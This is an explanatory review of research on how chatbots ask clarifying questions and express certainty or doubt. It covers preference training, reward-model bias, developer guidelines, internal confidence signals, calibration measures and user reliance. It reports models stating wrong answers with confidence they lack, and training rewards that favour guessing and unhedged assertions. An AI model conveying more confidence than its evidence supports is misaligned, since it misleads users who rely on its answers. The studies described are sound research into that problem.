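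### The effect of preference training

GPT-4 asked follow-up questions in 12.3% of its emotional support messages. An instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, trained by an older method, asked them in 29.4%, about as often as people did. This suggested that models were asking less because of later training rather than a lack of ability.

To test this, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model whose inner workings are public, in two stages. They first trained it on examples of good answers, which had no clear effect on its agreement with human supporters. They then used preference training, which trains a model to favour the answer a rater chose from a pair. As preference training continued, agreement fell for all three grounding acts.

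With preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, above the human rate of 12.9%. So the model may have become worse at choosing when to acknowledge, even as it did so more often. In another set of models, which learned from real people's preferences, the average frequency of grounding acts fell by 7% or 12%, depending on the training method, and agreement with humans fell by about 40%.

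A likely reason is found in the Mistral training data, where only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Raters who see a single exchange can easily reward an answer that looks complete, but they don't see the later misunderstanding that a question might have prevented.

A prompt that encouraged grounding acts didn't solve the problem. With it, 42.3% of GPT-3.5's messages contained follow-up questions, about one and a half times the human rate. Its agreement with humans rose to 0.26 on follow-up questions but was slightly worse than chance on clarifying questions.

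### Who repairs misunderstandings in real chats?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares real users' chats, taken from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat records, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The table gives the percentage of each party's messages that contained each act.

| Act | Chats with a model | Chats with a human assistant |
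|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords a request | 5% | 4% |
| User asks for or gives clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

The paper's summary describes language models as three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison are the models' own users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified as rarely as the models, at a rate of 2%, and seem to have managed with few corrections. Their tasks may have left less to misunderstand, and the authors warn against comparing the collections directly. Models and human assistants differed more in follow-up requests. The models' users made these requests 15.6 times as often as the models did, while MultiWOZ users made them only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants.

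This study also found that models acknowledged too much, which the paper describes as giving a false sense of understanding. The 2023 study found the opposite for GPT-3.5, but the studies defined acknowledgement differently. The 2025 study counted repeating part of a request ("I can help you write a story") even when the message went on to other things, so the opening of the Porto reply would count. The finding is tentative because a language model did the labelling, and the 108 messages used to test it contained only four acknowledgements.

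Early misunderstandings predicted later ones. In WildChat, a user's turn had a 12% chance of signalling a failure at the start of a conversation, but a 30% chance if it followed a turn that had signalled one. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%.

That doesn't necessarily mean one failure leads to another, because a difficult request or a demanding user could produce several. Biswas and Lin found a similar pattern in disputes. Users disputed 34.6% of answers when they had disputed the previous one, but only 10.1% when they had accepted it. Shuffling the order of the pairs within each conversation reduced the gap from about 25 percentage points to about 18. Most of the repetition therefore came from some conversations having more disputes overall, but an early correction is still a useful warning that more trouble is likely.

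### Do newer models ask more?

The models in these comparisons are now old, but newer ones seem to do the same. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models in longer exchanges and found that they tended to answer too early and did worse as the conversation went on.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 250 real requests to a commercial assistant. They made two vague versions of each request. One hid what the user wanted done, and the other also removed details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often each model asked a question before answering.

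| Model | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The test's standard is that a chatbot should respond to every vague request with a clarifying question, which is stricter than many users would be. If someone asks for help with an article and mentions five bullet points, a summary is a sensible guess. Guessing almost every time is harder to defend when both the goal and the details are missing.

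As in 2023, prompting made a model ask more questions but did not make it much better at choosing when to ask. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, a prompt that encouraged questions. It responded with questions to 47.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, but also to 42.8% of requests that were already complete. After training that rewarded useful questions, the rates were 91.2% for the vaguest requests and 5.2% for complete ones. The users in these tests were simulated and always cooperative, so real people might give less helpful replies.

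Asking more questions could also have a drawback. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that users who feel understood after answering a clarifying question may put less effort into checking what the chatbot then tells them.

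## Why do language models produce these phrases?

Developers build a chatbot by training a model to predict human text, then training it on example dialogues, and then rewarding some replies over others. When someone uses the chatbot, the developer's instructions usually come before the user's message. Each of these steps can make a phrase such as "I'm certain" more or less common, sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

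### Learning from text and from example dialogues

A base model is one that has had only the first kind of training. It tends to produce "I'm certain" where the people who wrote its training text would have written it. If people on a quiz forum often answer questions about capitals with phrases like "I'm pretty sure it's Nouakchott", the model learns that "I'm pretty sure" can come before the name of a capital.

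Example dialogues then teach the model to write as one particular character. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that they learn from conversations and play only one participant, the assistant. One of its approved sample replies, to someone who doubts that the Earth is round, begins, "I understand why you'd feel that way". A model that learns from replies like this will produce "I understand" where an attentive human helper would say it.

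### How nine models from 2023 expressed certainty

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families between June and November 2023. They used 284 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and combined each question with 49 prompts. One prompt asked only for the answer. The others asked the model to explain its reasoning, show how certain it was, or do both. Across the nine models, this produced 125,244 queries. The researchers found the epistemic markers with search patterns that they refined by hand.

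When the prompt asked only for an answer, about 5% of replies contained an epistemic marker, according to the paper's text (its table gives 0%). When the prompt asked for markers, about 65% did. Across all prompts except the simplest, 20% of replies contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, while two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, did the opposite.

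Answers with strengtheners were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for hedged answers and an expected 75% for random guessing. The markers were therefore some guide to accuracy, but a reader who took "I'm certain" literally would have been badly misled.

To find out where this confidence came from, the researchers compared three related GPT-3 models: a base model, one that had also learned from examples, and one that had been through both that training and preference training. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, and the third did the reverse. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat versions had received both later kinds of training, so this comparison can't show which kind caused the change.

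### Why preference training discourages hedges

Preference training often uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two replies a person would choose. It gives each reply a score, R. In the standard method, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), so only the difference between the scores affects the prediction. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

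Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, along with openings such as "I think it's". They also counted markers in four sets of paired replies used to train the model.

| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen replies | Share of rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | not reported | not reported |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
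| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

By the formula above, a gap of 5.89 in score between a plain statement and a hedge means a predicted 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain statement. But in direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged replies only 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than replies with strengtheners. They also chose plain replies slightly more often than replies with strengtheners.

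This seems at odds with the finding that preference-trained models used so many strengtheners. A likely explanation is that most of the prompts included a request for a marker, which ruled out the plain statement. The strengthener scored 2.68 higher than the other remaining option.

The annotators may also have rejected hedged replies because more of them were wrong, not because they disliked hedging. If people hedge when they are unsure, hedged replies will contain more mistakes, and a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject more of them. The counts don't show how much each reason contributed.

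Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by changing only the confidence attached to an answer. They took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each reply, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even for replies that people had rejected.

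The researchers also asked two pairs of models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Before preference training, the models' ratings varied. Afterwards, nearly all were near the top of the scale. These ratings were numbers given on request, so they are only indirect evidence about phrases such as "I'm sure".

Leng and colleagues also tried two remedies. One retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The other changed the reward during training:

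> reward = q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5)

Here q is the reply's score without its confidence rating, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and a reply that scores one point below average loses 0.8. Both methods improved calibration. On one set of school mathematics problems, the first method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with ordinary preference training. Neither method needed an answer key, but without one, both inherit any mistakes in the preference data or the reward model.

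### What later training changed

Developers have replaced all of these chatbots, but the bias in reward models remains. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested newer reward models, and all of them significantly preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer contained a hedge. The same study developed a correction that reduced the bias. The corrected models still preferred a direct answer when they could already tell which answer was right.

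Many developers also train models by rewarding correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The program doesn't mark answers down for hedging, but this training can still encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

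*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open model Tülu 3 through training on example dialogues, preference training and training with checkable rewards. The model's probabilities became more concentrated on its preferred words at each stage. After the last stage, 3.83% of the results were confident errors, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% more than after preference training. The study measured confidence from the model's probabilities, so the confidence of its wording may have changed by a different amount.

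Developers can change how answers are scored. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises its points should then answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold a user faces when deciding whether to accept an answer. The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help (a threshold of 50%) and 100 for medical diagnosis (about 99%).

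Rewards can also produce too many hedges. A model being trained to caption images can avoid a penalty for a doubtful claim by hedging it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) therefore allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. A hedge learned without such a penalty might show only that hedging increased the reward in training.

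Recent models do hedge without being asked, but most of their mistakes still sound confident. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. The 5% figure from 2023 came from multiple-choice questions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. Even so, without prompting, a chatbot is now far more likely to state a mistake plainly than to add "I'm certain".

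### What developers ask for

Developers can change a chatbot's wording after training through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make it more conversational. In March it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce both "caveats" and "overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback. Prompts tried in *MetaFaith* (2025) include one that gives the model "a shy and bashful personality" and another that tells it to imagine being a light bulb that flickers when it is unsure. A prompt like the shy personality one can add hedges without changing what the model can answer correctly.

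The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* tells models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It asks for everyday language instead of percentages unless someone requests numbers. When a model has no good guess, the suggested wording includes "I don't know". When it has a guess that could easily be wrong, the suggestions include "I think" and "It might be". The document ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

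1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

On this ranking, a hedge makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better. Suppose hedging makes a right answer worse for the user by *a* and a wrong answer better by *b*. Hedging then helps on average when the chance of being right is below b/(a + b). If *b* is three times *a*, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI doesn't give values for *a* and *b*, but it does ask for more caution when a mistake would do more harm.

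One pair of examples in the *Model Spec* involves MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it. The *Model Spec* approves stating it plainly and treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor flaw. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely published, so the *Model Spec* approves the reply "I'm not sure", with advice to use the proper tool. In another example, it rejects the claim that exactly 127 species of large animals died out in the last ice age and approves "over 100".

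The same document helps explain why chatbots ask so few clarifying questions. It says a model should usually attempt an answer and state its assumptions. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and offers to help if the user meant another Rochester. Asking which Rochester the user means counts as a violation. But the model should ask questions when a user wants help with a Valentine's card to their husband, because a generic card would be of little use.

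Users and the businesses building on OpenAI's models can override these default rules, sometimes just through the context of a request. OpenAI reports that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

As part of honesty, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Needless hedging can also break this rule. Under the constitution, Claude's confidence should also rest on evidence and sound reasoning. The document describes deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people as "epistemic cowardice". Businesses can give Claude a different name and personality, but they can't instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them.

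These documents can shape the earlier stages too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays "a crucial role" in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training examples and to rank replies. A written rule about confidence can therefore affect the dialogues Claude learns from and the replies that training rewards.

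Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models followed these rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier Anthropic constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. The scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they are weak evidence about hedging in particular.

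### Is there a confidence signal behind the words?

A model can follow such rules only if it has an internal signal that varies with how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. Gemma first answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then gave it each question and answer again and asked it to choose a confidence category such as "Almost certain".

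Researchers compared two explanations of how Gemma produces a confidence rating. The model might compute its confidence from the question and answer only when it reaches the request for a rating. Or it might form a confidence signal while processing the answer and retrieve it later. Gemma processes text in order, and its computation at each point can use only what came before, so anything that happens at the line break just after the answer can't depend on the request that follows.

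The researchers first used activation steering, which changes a model's internal values, called activations, while it runs. They found activation patterns that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and added these patterns at different points. Adding the high-confidence pattern at the line break raised the confidence that Gemma later stated, and adding the low-confidence pattern lowered it. Adding either pattern one position later had no effect. A model processes text through a series of layers, and steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the point where Gemma was about to state its confidence. This suggests that the signal formed at the line break before reaching the later point.

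The second method, activation patching, tested whether the line break held enough information to affect the rating. When the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages from other questions, Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence. The researchers also moved activations from one question's line break to another's. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence for a high-confidence one, although the text of that question and its answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised stated confidence.

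Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a model's computation at one point use information from earlier points. Stopping the final position from using the question and answer directly changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. With a short prompt, stopping the final position from using the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from using the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. So the information seems to travel from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the final position had no effect, perhaps because the signal could take other routes.

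These results suggest that confidence phrases are not only imitation. Activations from another question moved the rating towards that question's confidence, which should not happen if "Almost certain" were just a common phrase to write after a trivia answer. The rating also reflected more than the probability of the answer's words. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But the extra information did not make the rating a better guide to accuracy. The average probability of the answer's words separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.71 for the stated confidence.

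The study does not show that ordinary hedges use the same signal. Gemma rated its confidence because the researchers asked it to, and a check found no hedges in its answers. The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found also forms after the answer, whereas the hedge in "I think it's Nouakchott" comes before it. Steering just before the answer had no effect on the rating. A model that works through a problem before replying could settle on an answer first and then hedge it. The researchers found a similar signal in one such model, but again only for ratings they had requested.

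Other studies suggest that models can go wrong in turning this signal into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small group of components that push stated confidence upwards whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) increased the activity of 20 internal features linked to expressions of uncertainty in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which made its replies less certain, especially about improbable events. This shows that researchers can make a model sound more doubtful by changing these features, but not that the features normally respond when an answer is doubtful.

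A model's activations can also contain information about its reliability that is missing from its replies. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) found that estimates from programs that read models' activations directly could be substantially better than the confidence the models had been trained to state.

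## Do a model's words match its confidence and accuracy?

Researchers can test a chatbot's use of "probably" for calibration or faithfulness, and a model can pass either test while failing the other. A calibration test compares the word with how often the answers containing it are right, while a faithfulness test compares it with the model's internal confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and writes "probably" in every reply. On 50 questions it gives the same answer every time it's asked, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its answer changes about half the time, and 25 are right. In total 70% of its answers are right, and people on average take "probable" to mean 70%, so the model is well calibrated. But it isn't faithful, because it uses the same word whether its answer never changes or changes about half the time. The model with the old timetable has the opposite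 problem, because its "I'm certain" is faithful but wrong.

### How often "probably" is right

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, set aside what people take a phrase to mean and counted how often answers containing it were correct. They call the result marker confidence:

> Conf(W, D, M) = (1/|Q_W|) × Σ I(M(q))

Here W is the marker, D is a set of questions and M is the model. Q_W is the set of questions whose answers contain the marker, |Q_W| is their number, and I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Despite its name, marker confidence measures accuracy.

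Suppose a model writes "probably" in 50 answers about geography and gets 40 right. Its marker confidence there is 80%. It also writes "probably" in 50 answers about medicine and gets 30 right, or 60%. A user who loses three units from a wrong answer and gains one from a right answer should accept only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right. If that user learned from the geography answers how often "probably" is right, they would also accept the medical answers and lose an average of 0.6 units on each. Pooling the two sets gives 70%, which obscures the difference between the subjects.

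Liu and colleagues looked for such shifts in seven models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used seven datasets of questions on general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, medicine and law, and prompted the models to include one epistemic marker in each answer. They measured how often answers with each marker were correct on one batch of questions, then used that rate to predict accuracy on another batch.

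| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The marker's accuracy on the same dataset | 8.2 points |
| The marker's accuracy on a different dataset | 17.7 points |
| A percentage stated by the model | 16.6 points |

The comparison with percentages favours the markers, because the researchers used an answer key to work out how often answers with each marker were correct, but took the percentages as stated. Users don't normally have an answer key to help them interpret the markers.

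The small error within a dataset also doesn't show that the models chose their words well. If a model is right 70% of the time and uses its markers at random, the answers with each marker will be right about 70% of the time, and the prediction will be nearly perfect. This may partly explain the result, since the accuracy of individual markers tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset (average correlation 0.76), and markers within a dataset differed little in accuracy.

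People can learn what someone means by probability words by noticing how that person ranks them. This would be hard with these models because their rankings vary between datasets. The correlation between a model's ranking of markers on one dataset and its ranking on another averaged 0.21, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. The best model reached 0.37. More accurate models ranked the markers more consistently, but seven models are too few to say much about why.

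Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for having so few markers that signal a very low chance of being right. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a common marker with an accuracy below 10%. This criticism seems too harsh, since three of the datasets consisted of yes-or-no questions. On those questions, a model that was right less than 10% of the time when it wrote "I doubt it" could give the opposite answer instead, and answers given with a phrase that means "I have no idea" should be right about half the time.

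### What the words sound like to readers

Answers containing a given marker can be right at a consistent rate and still mislead readers, if that rate doesn't match what the marker ordinarily means. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) therefore collected people's ratings of hedged sentences in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. Four models answered 200 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset at five levels of confidence. Their sentences ranged from flat statements to "If memory serves, Ken Noda would have been 20" and outright refusals. Crowd workers gave 10,000 of these sentences five ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 100.

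Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average that their most reliable workers gave for that level of confidence. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings remained, and 1,622 sentences had enough of them to stay in the dataset. This removed obvious mistakes, such as a score of 100 for a refusal, but it probably removed a lot of honest disagreement too. The researchers accept that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Their scores therefore describe how a typical reader interprets a sentence, and many readers will interpret it differently.

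They used these ratings to train a small program that converts a model's wording into a confidence percentage, then compared the percentages with accuracy. They tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to hedge when uncertain. The table gives results for SimpleQA. The calibration error is the average gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right. The separation score is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the wording doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

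| Model | Calibration error: ordinary prompt / told to hedge | Separation score: ordinary prompt / told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 / 47 points | 0.50 / 0.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48 / 34 points | 0.76 / 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 / 20 points | 0.62 / 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70 / 43 points | 0.55 / 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 / 43 points | 0.50 / 0.57 |

GPT-5's wording did not indicate which answers were right under the ordinary prompt, which is closer to what most users type. Claude Sonnet 4 improved so much with a single instruction that it must have had usable information about its own mistakes, and its default wording mostly left that information out. The same instruction made almost no difference to GPT-5. In a separate test, GPT-5's hedging improved when it could reason before answering.

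Easier questions can make a model look better calibrated without making its wording more useful. GPT-5 Mini correctly answered about 20% of the questions in SimpleQA and nearly 60% in NQ-Open, which uses questions people typed into a search engine. Its calibration error fell from 48 points to 25 on the easier set, because a confident tone is less misleading when more answers are right. But its separation score worsened from 0.76 to 0.54. Part of that drop may come from refusals, which the researchers counted as zero confidence when computing the separation score but left out of the calibration error.

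### Comparing each claim with the model's internal confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure that needs no answer key. For a reply that makes n claims,

> faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

The decisiveness of a claim A, dec(A), is the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. To estimate the model's confidence, conf(A), the researchers asked the model the same question 20 more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the claim. The vertical bars mean that the formula uses the size of the gap between decisiveness and confidence, whichever is higher, so needless hedging lowers the score just as unfounded certainty does.

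In one of their examples, a reply calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose readers give the first claim a probability of 1 and none of the 20 new answers contradicts it. The gap is then 0. Suppose readers give the birth year 0.5, but only two of the new answers name a different year, so the model's confidence is 0.9. That gap is 0.4, and the reply scores 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Stating the year plainly would have reduced the second gap to 0.1 and raised the score to 0.95.

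A model that is nearly always confident could get a high simple average of these scores without ever adjusting its wording. If its confidence were 0.95 on every question, for example, it could score 0.95 by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and gave each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 while its confidence averages about 0.5 across the bands.

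The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, with or without worked examples, only 2 of the 20 results were above 0.60. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on questions that included many obscure people and places, but only 0.53 when the prompt also contained examples. The models added hedges when asked, but often to answers they gave consistently rather than to answers they kept changing.

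These models are old, and more recent ones hedge without being asked. The measurement also has some error, because Yona and colleagues used a language model to judge how decisive each answer sounded. Its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people read 18 probability phrases. But when Tao and colleagues tried the same scoring method on their larger dataset, with GPT-5 as the judge, its scores typically differed from human ratings by about 17 points, compared with about 7 for their own small program.

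### Does a model use hedges consistently in its own way?

Yona's measure assumes that a model's hedges mean the same as a person's. A model might instead write "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is about 80%. This would confuse a new user, but a regular user could learn it, or a program could translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models' hedges consistently match their internal confidence in this way in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

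They calculated a marker's internal confidence, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences where the marker appears. Like Yona and colleagues, they estimated confidence from how often repeated answers contradicted a sentence. If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then "perhaps" has a value of 0.8 for that model on that dataset. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt asked for short answers with at most one marker per sentence when the model was uncertain. They used seven measures:

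| What they measured | Scale | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Error when applying a marker's value to new questions from the same dataset | 0 is best | 0.08 and 0.16 |
| Error when applying it to a different dataset | 0 is best | 0.12 and 0.29 |
| Variation in one marker's value between datasets | 0 is no variation | 0.11 and 0.40 |
| Variation between markers within a dataset | 0 is no variation | 0.08 and 0.29 |
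| Whether markers keep the same order across datasets | 1 is the same order | 0.32 and 0.90 |
| Whether markers' values rise with accuracy on a dataset | 1 is a perfect match | 0.07 and 0.70 |
| Whether markers' values rise with faithfulness as people would judge it | 1 is a perfect match | −0.66 and 0.68 |

Every model's error was larger on a different dataset. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that matched 80% confidence in one kind of task could easily match 55% in another. Markers also tended to express less confidence on datasets where a model was less accurate, so the same "likely" expressed less confidence on a hard quiz than on an easy one.

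Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked the most stable, with errors of 0.13 and 0.12 on different datasets, but their markers also differed least from one another. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so if a model's markers average 0.8, a variation of 0.08 means a typical marker is only about 0.06 from that average. When "possibly", "probably" and "almost certainly" all go with roughly 80% confidence, their meanings are stable, but a reader learns nothing from which one the model uses.

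The order of the markers held up better. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was at least 0.68. However, Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers, and when they removed it, most of the correlations they highlight dropped sharply:

| Model | Ranking correlation with plain statements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
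| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Most of these models were therefore fairly consistent about when to hedge but much less so about which hedge to use. Readers can learn more from whether a claim is hedged than from whether the hedge is "likely" or "probably".

The 2025 study may have found such a low ranking correlation partly because its models were prompted to include a marker in every answer, which presumably made plain statements rare. The two studies also tested different models, and one ranked markers by accuracy while the other ranked them by internal confidence, so the higher figures in 2026 don't show that models have improved.

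### When models say they don't know

A model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by a company that compares AI models, covers factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The company reports a "hallucination rate" for each model:

> hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

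The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at their highest effort setting. The lowest rates on the company's results page were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

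It is easy to misread 59% as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Two invented models that each face 100 questions show the difference:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| Model B | 20 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 17% |

Model B has a far lower hallucination rate than Model A. But someone who believes every answer from Model B will be wrong slightly more often than one who believes every answer from Model A, and will get a quarter as many right answers.

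Claude Fable 5.2 probably resembles Model A. At its highest effort setting, it had the best accuracy in the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Those were roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, so even the most accurate model had a hallucination rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

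Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. But some wrong answers are not guesses. A model that learned a wrong date and repeats it every time has no internal uncertainty to express, and only better information would correct it. The ideal rate is also not necessarily zero. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model should answer any question it has more than a 50% chance of getting right. If it answers 100 questions with well-calibrated confidence of 60%, it will get about 40 wrong, and each of those errors will raise its hallucination rate.

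The formula also has no category for hedged answers. A wrong date that follows "I'm not sure, but" presumably counts the same as one stated plainly, even though the hedge gives the user a reason to check it.

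## Do expressions of certainty and doubt change whether people rely on an answer?

A hedge protects people from a wrong answer only if they respond to it, for example by checking or rejecting the answer. Researchers test whether they do by showing people answers with different wording and recording what they do next.

### Doubt added at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the internet. One group worked without AI, while three others saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong, which made accepting every answer no better than guessing.

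One of the three groups saw only answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

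The estimates in the table account for differences between participants and between questions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw plain answers, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
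| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | not asked |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | not asked |
| Participant's answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

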